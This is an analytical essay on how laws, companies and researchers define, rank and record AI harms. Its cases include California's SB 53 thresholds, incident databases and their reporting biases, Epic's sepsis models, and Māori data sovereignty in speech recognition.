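Legal thresholds need no averages because they list several harms and attach the same duties to each. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a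 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft lists the same $1 billion but more than 100 people, which gives $10 million per person. The analysis of a later draft lists 50 people, so legislators doubled the implied amount per person between the two drafts.

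New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), this definition replaced a different term in the original version. The governor signed the amended law in March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A developer working in both states therefore has to apply only one exchange rate between unlike harms.

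Companies also set their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This wording is too loose to give an exact exchange rate between people and dollars, but equating 2,000 people with $200 billion, for example, would put each death or grave injury at $100 million.

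For comparison, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life at $13.7 million for 2024, and it uses this figure to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. The figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

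| Source of the rate | People | Money | Money per person | Compared with $13.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi table, start of level 3 | 1 death | $1M | $1M | 1/14 |
| Delphi table, top of level 4 | 1 million deaths | $10B | $10,000 | 1/1,370 |
| Delphi table, start of level 5 | 1 million deaths | $100B | $100,000 | 1/137 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1B | $20M | 1.5 times |
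| OpenAI's severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100M | About 7 times |

A higher rate gives more weight to people and less to money. Compared with the rate federal regulators use, the Delphi table gives far too much weight to money, while the two state laws come surprisingly close. At the department's rate, 50 deaths are worth $685 million, not far below the laws' $1 billion in damage. But the department values a serious injury at about a tenth of a life, so 50 of them come to roughly $72 million. The laws treat 50 serious injuries as equal to $1 billion in damage, perhaps because legislators didn't want developers arguing over how many of the injured would survive.

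The amount of money a definition equates with each person is also separate from how much harm is needed to meet the definition. OpenAI's definition puts the most weight on each person relative to money, but an accident that killed 500 people would not meet it, even though that is ten times California's limit.

Like the highest-level rule, a test that joins its thresholds with "or" never adds different harms together. A cyberattack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither part of the definition, while one that kills 51 people and damages nothing meets the first part. The law therefore covers only the second attack, although at the department's rate its harm is about $700 million and the first attack's is about $1.4 billion.

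SB 53 compares harms differently in its reporting rules. Developers must report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, but a loss of control that destroys $900 million of property and hurts nobody doesn't qualify on that ground. This ranking is close to the strict priority that some philosophers give to bodily harm.

Inflation will slowly lower the money threshold in real terms. After ten years of 3% inflation, $1 billion would buy what $744 million buys today, and the rate would be about $15 million per person in today's dollars. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

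The definitions omit rights. A model that wrongly denied benefits to a million people would create no catastrophic risk under either law unless it also caused enough deaths, injuries or property damage through the listed conduct. Leaving rights out avoids the false precision of ranking voter suppression against 99 deaths, but it gives rights no weight in this part of the law. Other statutes on discrimination and privacy still apply, so the omission is less serious than it would be in a general scale of harm.

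### Assessing each right separately

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that involves any of the following: a death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; major disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition doesn't specify a number of people or an amount in euros, and the Act doesn't assign a monetary value to rights.

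Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The organisation has to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people it may affect, what harm they may suffer, how humans will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. It then notifies the regulator of the results, which do not have to include a total score.

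In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the law professor Alessandro Mantelero proposes a method for these assessments. The assessor takes one right at a time and estimates how likely the system is to interfere with it and how severe the interference would be, including how hard it would be to reverse. Mantelero rejects combining the results for different rights into one index. A city that uses software to detect benefit fraud can't make up for discriminating against immigrants by protecting everyone's data unusually well, because the immigrants are entitled to equal treatment regardless.

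Scoring each right separately fits how courts handle rights better than a sum does. It also helps the organisation see what to fix, since a high score for discrimination points to a particular fault, unlike a total of 14 out of 25. Assessors still have to combine ordinal levels of likelihood and severity for each right, so the problems of multiplying levels can return on a smaller scale.

Scoring each right separately is less helpful when protecting one right endangers another. To find out whether its software discriminates, a city may need to record people's ethnicity, which increases the risk to their privacy. Separate scores show this conflict but can't resolve it. European courts would ask whether the extra data is necessary and proportionate to the aim. They would judge the individual case and give reasons that the people affected can challenge. Their judgement may imply a trade-off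 between privacy and equality, but it doesn't set a fixed rate for trading one against the other that the city must use in later cases.

### Decisions that depend on the scales

The statutes have the most direct effect. Under SB 53, large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, consider those assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Moving the threshold from 50 people to 500 would change which risks a company has to write about. It wouldn't automatically block a release, because the law requires developers to follow their own published frameworks and doesn't set a maximum level of risk. The state's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until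 January 2027, so there is no official count yet of incidents that met the definition.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm may have influenced its decision in April 2025 to drop persuasion from its framework's tracked categories and leave it to other policies. The framework reserves its closest tracking for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. Political manipulation can do great damage without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars, so it fits the definition badly. But severity was only one of several criteria, and OpenAI hasn't shown that persuasion would have stayed on the list under a definition that included democratic rights.

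There is less evidence that the research scales have influenced decisions. Saeri and colleagues hope their results will guide researchers, governments and companies, but they name no organisation that has changed its spending because of them. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study. A bank that followed the ranking might spend more on protection against cyberattacks and less on preventing overreliance on AI, which came 20th by severity. But overreliance came eighth when the same experts named their three greatest concerns, so a bank that used those answers could set a different budget. Vei and colleagues suggest that the EU could use their index to set priorities, but they also give no example of anyone doing so.

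TIME reports that the incident tracker's makers hope it will help policymakers sort large numbers of reports and spot trends. A regulator with 1,600 incidents and three inspectors could use the ratings to decide which files to open first. If the scale equated different harms wrongly, inspectors who read the files before acting would lose some time. Inspectors who opened only incidents rated level 4 or above would not read about a breach affecting 900,000 people or an accident that killed 99.

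## Predicted harms compared with records from deployed systems

Incident records are the main evidence on whether the harms developers list match those that occur. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares the risks that developers mention on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, with 967 risks that researchers named in 43 frameworks and with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies mainly on news reports. The study sorted all these risks and incidents into the same seven categories, mostly with a language model. The top row here combines two of the categories.

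| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and technical faults account for half of the recorded incidents, so developers have good reason to worry about them. But developers rarely mention malicious use, which consists mostly of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In one incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", but this warning would do little to help anyone foresee that scam.

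The developers' column is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 64,116 model cards (the pages that describe each model) with a section on risks, about 85% had nothing substantial in it, usually because the developer had left the website's template blank. Many of the others were copies, and the comparison counts every copy, so a warning copied from one model to hundreds of adaptations counts hundreds of times.

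Percentages can also make a good prediction look bad. Suppose bias incidents stay at 100 a year while scams rise from 100 to 300. Bias falls from 50% of incidents to 25%, so a developer who devoted half of a risk list to bias would seem to have exaggerated it. Model cards also seldom predict how often a harm will occur, and the study compares them with incidents that mostly involved other developers' models.

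### What companies told investors

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, made a closer comparison by checking whether the company behind each incident had already warned of that type of risk. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers sorted these warnings and the incidents into 24 types, and found 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after.

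In 45% of these incidents, the company had disclosed the type of risk beforehand. In 50%, it disclosed the risk neither beforehand nor in its next report. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 62% of system failures, such as false output and security holes, but for only 1% of harms to social systems, such as disinformation and concentrated power. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

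These filings are for investors, so a missing risk doesn't prove that the company failed to foresee it. Disinformation, for example, may cost the company too little to mention. On the other hand, the matching was lenient, and almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but a company that lists more types of risk will match more incidents even if it has become no better at telling which risks are likely. For harms to social systems, the share was still 96% from 2024 onwards.

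### Who suffers the recorded harms

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read 499 incident reports from the AIID and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, and 56 involved hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as facts, as a contributing factor. A test that grades a chatbot's answers mainly covers harms to the person asking, but most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as women whose faces appeared in pornographic deepfakes.

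Li and colleagues contrast this with a study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024) of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, where most of the victims were people using the system. Experience with older AI may therefore be a poor way to predict whom generative AI will harm. However, the studies also differ in method, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify incidents and Li and colleagues did so by hand.

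Existing taxonomies covered the kinds of harm fairly well. Li and colleagues started from earlier taxonomies and found only one harm missing from them, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". For instance, several magazines closed their online submission portals after a flood of poor AI-generated stories. Coders who begin with a list will tend to fit new events into it, so the true number of missing harms may be higher. Still, this is evidence that taxonomies are not hopelessly incomplete, although they are much less useful for predicting which harms will be common.

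In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 196 to the model's behaviour and 779 to how people designed, deployed or governed the product around it. Most of the rest involved deliberate misuse or other abuse. They conclude that tests of models alone can't predict the harms most often documented for children.

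That conclusion depends heavily on one label. The largest group of causes, with 398 incidents, is "violation of contextual norms", such as Snap's chatbot discussing unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues count this as a deployment failure, but a tester could have found it by asking the same questions from a 13-year-old's account. Li and colleagues put a category with nearly the same name under development failures. If all 398 incidents were attributed to the model instead of deployment, the model would account for 594 incidents and deployment for 381. Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that their coders agreed on causes only well enough to support tentative conclusions.

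CSET concluded from AI Incident Database reports that harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, because many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. This is a reasonable argument against regulating only the most powerful models. But simple systems have been in use for longer, so we can't infer the risk per use from the number of incidents.

### Why a lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety

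*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a lasting record and get it to somebody who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

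Differences at each step compound. Suppose each of the six steps lets through 90% of the harms from an American chatbot, but only 50% of those from a credit-scoring system in a country with few reporters covering technology. About 53% of the chatbot's harms would reach the database, against under 2% of the credit system's. If both systems caused the same number of harms, the database would contain about 34 times as many from the chatbot.

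These percentages are invented, but the direction of the bias is well documented. Mengesha and colleagues report that news-based databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. For example, they say a database would probably miss a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

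The AIID's coverage also depends on the habits of a few volunteers. Just 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly after coming across a news story. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) recounts a conversation with a prolific contributor who stopped looking for more reports on an incident when the articles became repetitive or time ran out. Some contributors search in other languages with translation software, but a scandal that only the Amharic press covers still enters the database only if one of them finds it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) adds that submitters' and reviewers' countries and politics may affect what they record and how they classify it.

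The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news automatically, is much larger, with 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Its software groups articles over only four days, so later coverage of the same event may appear as a new incident. A death that leads to months of court reporting could therefore be counted several times.

A simple formula shows why an empty record proves so little:

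expected records = number of uses × harms per use × chance that a harm reaches the database

The medical assistant from the earlier example harmed about 35 in every 10,000 users in the rural district, so it would harm about 350 of 100,000 such users. If one in 1,000 of those harms reached the database, the expected number of records would be 0.35, and there would be a 70% chance of finding none. If one in 50 reached it, the expected number would be seven, and finding no records would be very surprising. An evaluator who doesn't know the reporting rate can therefore conclude little from finding no records.

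Comparing two years avoids part of this problem, because a reporting rate that stays the same cancels out when the evaluator divides one year's count by the other's. The number of uses may still change, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate trends in harm and exposure separately. But reporting rates can also change abruptly. When they searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, their estimate was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of that increase can't be a real increase in harm. It came mainly from entries that covered many conversations at once, including one about a statement from OpenAI on its users.

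As of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and none of those laws required companies to publish the reports.

Because of this bias, a database can rarely show that a predicted harm was exaggerated, though it can show that developers overlooked one, since even a few well-documented scams prove that scams happen. Social, economic and environmental harms make up 18% of the researchers' list but only 4% of incidents. That gap is not good evidence that the researchers exaggerated those risks, because job losses and pollution seldom reach a newspaper as a single event.

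### Facebook in Myanmar and northern Ethiopia

About 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook in 2018, according to an estimate in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook's Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). For many of them, Facebook was effectively the whole internet, so they probably had few other places to check a rumour. The same false post could do more damage there than in a country with many sources of news.

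Facebook commissioned BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) after the Myanmar army's violent campaign against the Rohingya minority in 2017. BSR, a non-profit consultancy, did the assessment between May and September 2018 and kept editorial control. BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people using the platform to spread division and incite violence. Facebook's Warofka (2018) accepted this conclusion in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* and listed better detection of hate speech among the company's improvements.

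Critics thought the assessment was too mild. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) argued that it avoided difficult questions that a UN fact-finding mission had raised about social media and mass atrocities. Facebook (2018) later updated its statement to report that it had begun giving UN investigators data it had preserved in 2018. The data may help establish who incited violence, but Facebook shared it too late to protect anyone.

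Two years after Facebook's admission, war broke out in northern Ethiopia. Amnesty International's *‘A death sentence for my father’* (2023) examined the company's part in abuses against people from the Tigray region between November 2020 and November 2022. According to Sabadin and colleagues' summary, Amnesty found that moderation systems failed to detect and properly handle posts targeting Tigrayans, while the company's algorithms spread those posts further. Addis Standard reports that Ethiopian civil society groups and human rights experts had repeatedly warned the company.

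Hardly anyone disputes that inciting violence is harmful, so the definition of harm did not fail in either country. Language coverage was a serious weakness. Sabadin and colleagues note that the communities most at risk spoke the languages that the systems served least. In Ethiopia, the local workflow also failed, because the company didn't act adequately on the warnings it received. More recent work has produced hate-speech data in fifteen African languages, annotated by native speakers, but models' performance on it still varies greatly by language.

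The Ethiopian warnings support Berman and colleagues' call to give affected communities more authority, because local groups saw the danger but lacked the power to make the company respond. They also complicate the paper's argument, because the groups were making a harm prediction that proved correct. We don't know how many other warnings to the company proved wrong, so this case can't show how accurate such groups usually are. Neither report can establish how much violence there would have been without Facebook.

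### The first Epic sepsis model

Hospital records allow a more exact comparison. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which supplies electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that scores patients' risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

Such a model is usually measured by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance. Several outside studies, including one by Andrew Wong and others in 2021, found that the model performed poorly. Reported AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found the same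 pattern across Epic's prediction tools, whose accuracy was lower and varied much more in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons why Epic's sepsis model performed poorly. The model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Such a model may look accurate in old records while giving the doctor little new information. Epic's definition of the outcome also didn't follow clinical criteria, so the harm itself was poorly defined. The model also generalised poorly to patients at other hospitals. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it in August 2025.

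### A prediction that held at new hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company reported AUROC values of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own. Wong and colleagues then tested the model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using scores it produced during ordinary care.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
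| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic's prediction held up well, which shows that predictions don't always fail when the setting changes. Michigan's result was just below the predicted range, Oregon's was within it, and the other two sites did better. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version scored higher at every site.

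However, each health system first adjusted the model using records of its own past patients, and Wong and colleagues can't say how it would have done otherwise. The procedure that carried over therefore includes learning about the new setting, and the result doesn't show that an unchanged model would work everywhere.

A hospital also can't use the AUROC to choose an alarm threshold. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of the cases in the test, while Emory needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases.

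A higher AUROC does not guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, mainly because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and the model's error rates at MetroHealth had stayed the same, about half of its flagged patients would have had sepsis. But those error rates would probably have risen, since the model did worse at hospitals that treat more complex cases.

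Local workflow also affected the results. The model can't give a reliable score during a patient's first hour in hospital without a blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases there, or only about 42% of all sepsis cases. At Emory, it caught about 54% of all cases. The model could be much less useful at a hospital with a slow laboratory than its AUROC suggests.

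The definition of sepsis may have made the model look more accurate than it was. A patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered certain tests and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small. The study wasn't designed to measure deaths, and it doesn't show whether the alerts save lives or whether checking 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours takes too much time away from other patients.

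## Two case reports: Indigenous language data and AI in schools

A developer can usually improve a speech model's performance in an Indigenous language by collecting more recordings, but some communities put control of those recordings first. Berman and colleagues use this conflict as their example of incommensurable impacts.

OpenAI released its speech recognition model Whisper in September 2022, after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. According to The Japan Times (2023), 1,381 of those hours, or about 0.2%, were in Māori. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, granted that a single model for many languages was ground-breaking. But in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they raised questions that would remain even if the model made fewer errors: where such developers got their Indigenous data, who gave them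 access to it, and who gave them the right to build something from it and release the result as open source.

### What Māori organisations ask for

Data sovereignty usually means that data fall under the laws of the country where they are stored. Te Mana Raraunga, a network that campaigns for Māori rights in data, wants Māori data to be under Māori governance. Its *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) claim a right to control how anyone collects, uses and reuses data about Māori people, their language or their environment. Anyone who collects such data needs free, prior and informed consent, and Māori decide which data are open and which are restricted. The principles also require data systems to benefit Māori, so the network is asking for useful technology as well as control.

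By contrast, Berman and colleagues write that some Aboriginal and Māori communities put managing cultural knowledge ahead of expanding access to language technology. Their source for the Aboriginal communities is *It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024). Cooper and Hutchinson also co-wrote the Berman paper. The 2024 study draws on interviews with 17 researchers who work in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. Most of the researchers reported that these communities want language technology mainly to pass on their culture.

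This evidence is second-hand, because most of the interviewees were non-Indigenous and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community. Cooper and colleagues also make a milder point, that researchers should support the passing on of knowledge and "not only" expand access.

It is also unclear from the interviews which accuracy gap matters. Some interviewees pointed out that many communities use Aboriginal English, Australian Kriol or Torres Strait Creole when dealing with clinics, schools and employers. A model could become much more accurate in a traditional language and still misunderstand a patient who speaks Kriol to a nurse.

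### A more accurate model that Te Hiku Media held back

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has archived its broadcasts since 1990 and uses them to build its own speech recognition. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, explain how the station decides whether a new version is ready. Engineers first calculate the word error rate:

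word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

Over several versions, this rate fell from 27% to 10%. The training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 over the same period, but the station also adopted a newer type of neural network, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the data.

Two or three language specialists also read the transcripts, and they rejected one version even though it had a lower error rate. Native speakers in the region often pronounce the Māori "wh" as h, while speakers elsewhere pronounce it as f. Earlier versions had handled this, but the new one sometimes transcribed *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which is gibberish. It also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that mark tense. The team would have released a model with that second error, since either word could be grammatical, but refused to release one that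 mistranscribed speakers from the five tribes the station is accountable to.

An average can hide such a fault. Suppose one speaker in ten comes from the Far North and the old model gets 10% of everyone's words wrong. The new one gets 20% wrong for Far North speakers and 8% for everyone else. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2%, even though the people who own the archive now see twice as many mistakes.

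The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to match the h sound to the letter h. The team then added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic audio that switches between languages. This fixed the fault and lowered the error rate further, so the specialists' veto delayed the work but did not reduce the model's final accuracy.

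Kukutai (2024) reports that Te Hiku's licence for its programming interface prohibits surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora (collections of text or speech). An IEEE Spectrum article that Telkom University (2026) reposted gives the system's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech.

### Why a combined score misstates the dispute

Suppose an evaluator tries to put accuracy and data sovereignty on one scale. In this invented example, a model gets 20% of Māori words wrong, and 1,000 hours of tribal recordings would reduce that to 12%. The evaluator awards one point for each percentage point cut from the error rate and deducts five for using recordings without permission. A developer who asks the tribes and accepts their refusal scores 0. One who takes the recordings anyway scores 8 − 5 = 3, so ignoring the refusal earns a higher score.

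A penalty of 10 would reverse the result in this case, but a developer who found recordings worth 11 points could still end up with a higher score by using them. A penalty above 20 would always be enough, since the model can gain at most 20 points, but it would be a veto in effect, and the evaluator could simply call it one.

The score also represents control as a quantity. If two developers trained identical models on the same 1,000 hours of recordings, one with the tribes' permission and one without, the error rates would be the same, but only the second developer would have wronged anybody. The communities claim the right to decide, and an evaluator who chooses the penalty takes part of that decision away from them.

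Communities can still trade control for accuracy. A tribe might license its recordings in return for money or a better model, and evaluators could then compare error rates as usual. Te Hiku's rule is similar because it first excludes any model that fails a necessary condition. Both the license and the rule act as thresholds, so evaluators don't have to decide how much accuracy would make up for a loss of control.

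### Indigenous groups that build or welcome these tools

In September 2025, University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) announced an artificial voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect that master's student Kingsley Eng made under Te Taka Keegan's supervision. In 1News' *What is real?* (2025), Keegan said that voices are identity and contrasted this one with the generic "pan-Māori" voice other tools may have. Google had offered the project money without restrictions, according to Te Ao Māori News (2026). So a community project can accept a large company's money without giving up its recordings.

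The February 2026 report described the voice as close to public release. By May, according to the article that Telkom University reposted, Keegan was discussing guardianship with the speaker's three tribes instead of releasing the model publicly. A Wellington company had donated a year of hosting and computing power.

Other Māori technologists are happy to use the large companies' models directly. In Walker and Soutar (2024), *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices*, Barry Soutar describes training Microsoft's tools to speak an East Coast dialect from about 10,000 sentences and 500 spoken phrases. Soutar rejects the worry that global models will make cultures alike. Soutar uses ChatGPT every day, and once used it to translate an obscure phrase in an old Taranaki song. Microsoft published the page and employs Dan Walker, so it is not a neutral source, but Soutar's enthusiasm is still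 evidence that Māori don't all share one view.

The technologist Amber Craig warns that companies will take Māori data offshore and sell it back to Māori (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Her community at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, is considering how to recover data about its land and water and host the data on its own land. Walker wants Māori to help shape AI and not simply consume it (Tukaki, 2026, *Who Owns the Future?*). In Canada, Simon Fraser University's *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026) describes AI-powered lessons intended to help Indigenous communities train new speakers. Most of these people want the technology and differ mainly over who should set the terms for its use.

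### Rewriting misinformation harms for schools

Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, accept the general taxonomies as starting points but think they are too general for a particular sector to use. They propose vernacularisation, a term they take from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's work on human rights. It means that a community takes the ideas it finds useful and reworks them to fit its own values. This differs from translation, in which specialists find local words for a fixed set of ideas. For example, schools vernacularising a taxonomy might rename "misinformation", split it up or decide that something else matters more, rather than just translate the word.

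The report on AI in schools lists four ways in which education differs from the rest of society, then applies them to misinformation. Education has its own privacy norms, teachers organise it around learning, it depends on relationships, and it aims to change pupils and society. A table compares a general account of misinformation harm, using Weidinger and colleagues' three layers, with the version for schools.

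| | General account | Version for schools |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Misinformation harms | Accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms |
| Definition | False or poor information gives people false beliefs | Learners receive information that looks correct but is wrong or reflects rejected reasoning |
| Capability | The model produces false statements | Students do badly in assessments because they lack knowledge or the AI marks them wrongly |
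| Human interaction | People believe the statements | Students fall behind, fail a class or lose a job opportunity, and relationships with teachers suffer |
| Social systems | Public trust falls | Trust in teachers and tools falls, and poorly prepared school-leavers disrupt the economy or weaken institutions |

Under the new definition, evaluators for schools would need to grade an AI maths tutor's working as well as its final answers. A tutor might reach the right answer by an invalid method, for example by "cancelling" the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. A benchmark that checks only final answers would pass the tutor, but a pupil who copied the method would get most other fractions wrong.

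Other parts of the rewriting would be harder to test. Kennedy and Vargas Campos include a "lost opportunity to drive self-transformation" among the harms, which an evaluator could count only with a much narrower definition. The capability row is also odd, because poor exam results measure students' performance, whereas Weidinger and colleagues' capability layer covers what the model does on its own.

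### Privacy and error in a classroom

Privacy rules in a school are looser in some ways than elsewhere and stricter in others. A teacher may read a pupil's work, note who is distracted and tell the parents about a bad mark. Few adults would accept an app that did this to them. But pupils also need a place where they can be wrong in front of others without lasting consequences, which Kennedy and Vargas Campos call "public privacy". If software reports every pupil's time on task and weak areas to the teacher, pupils may feel it intrudes on their relationship with that teacher. An ordinary privacy test could miss this because the data reach only someone entitled to see them.

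Kennedy and Vargas Campos think that misinformation does much more damage in education and may even be "catastrophic" there. One plausible reason is that pupils build later lessons on earlier ones. But they don't consider that teachers also catch mistakes. Suppose each uncorrected error does three times as much damage in a classroom as at home, but teachers catch nine errors in ten and nobody catches any at home. The average error would then do 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 times as much harm in the classroom as at home. Teachers would be an effect modifier, as pharmacists were for the medical assistant, and a pupil using the same AI tutor alone at night would have no teacher to catch its errors.

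Teachers may also suffer from the system's mistakes. Kennedy and Vargas Campos borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a system fails. If an AI tutor teaches a class badly, parents will probably complain to the teacher. An evaluator using the general taxonomies is unlikely to ask about this, so the rewriting is useful here.

However, the example doesn't meet the paper's own definition of vernacularisation. Kennedy and Vargas Campos write that communities must drive the process, but they wrote the table themselves, mostly from educational theory, and call it only "one plausible result". Pupils, teachers and parents might have produced a different list. A school that sees its job as preparing pupils for national exams might reject the claim that education exists to transform society.

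### What the two cases can prove

One well-documented case can refute a universal claim. Te Hiku's model shows that a developer can reduce errors in an Indigenous language while the community keeps control of its archive, and that a model with a better word error rate can be worse for its users. But Te Hiku's staff wrote the account, and communities that ran out of money or recordings are less likely to publish papers. We can't learn from this case how often community control works, or how accurate the model would have become without it.

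The schools example is a hypothesis about which harms evaluators miss. Nobody used the table in a school, so the example can't refute even a universal claim about outcomes. To test the hypothesis, researchers could randomly assign some schools to use a general taxonomy and others to write their own version with pupils and teachers. All the schools would record their predictions and then adopt the same AI tutor. A year later, independent reviewers could check which predictions came true and which problems had occurred that nobody listed.

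### Governance before prediction

Berman and colleagues propose a "governance-first approach", in which communities or governments would oversee a system in use and the people it affects would decide how to balance unlike harms. The first step is to set up representative bodies or work with existing ones. Taxonomies and tests would inform these bodies' decisions. Practical recommendations are outside the paper's scope.

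The proposal offers a good way to weigh harms that have no common unit. The people who will bear the harms have a strong claim to choose between them, and a developer has no special authority to make that choice for them. Te Hiku's specialists could weigh a confused tense marker against a garbled dialect because they knew what each would mean to listeners.

Governance still requires prediction. A tribe deciding whether to license its recordings needs to know how the buyer might use them, and a school board needs some idea of how often an AI tutor will be wrong. Te Hiku's veto also relied on a test. Berman and colleagues allow for this by treating evaluations as inputs, but they contrast governance with prediction in a way that makes the two look more like alternatives than they are.

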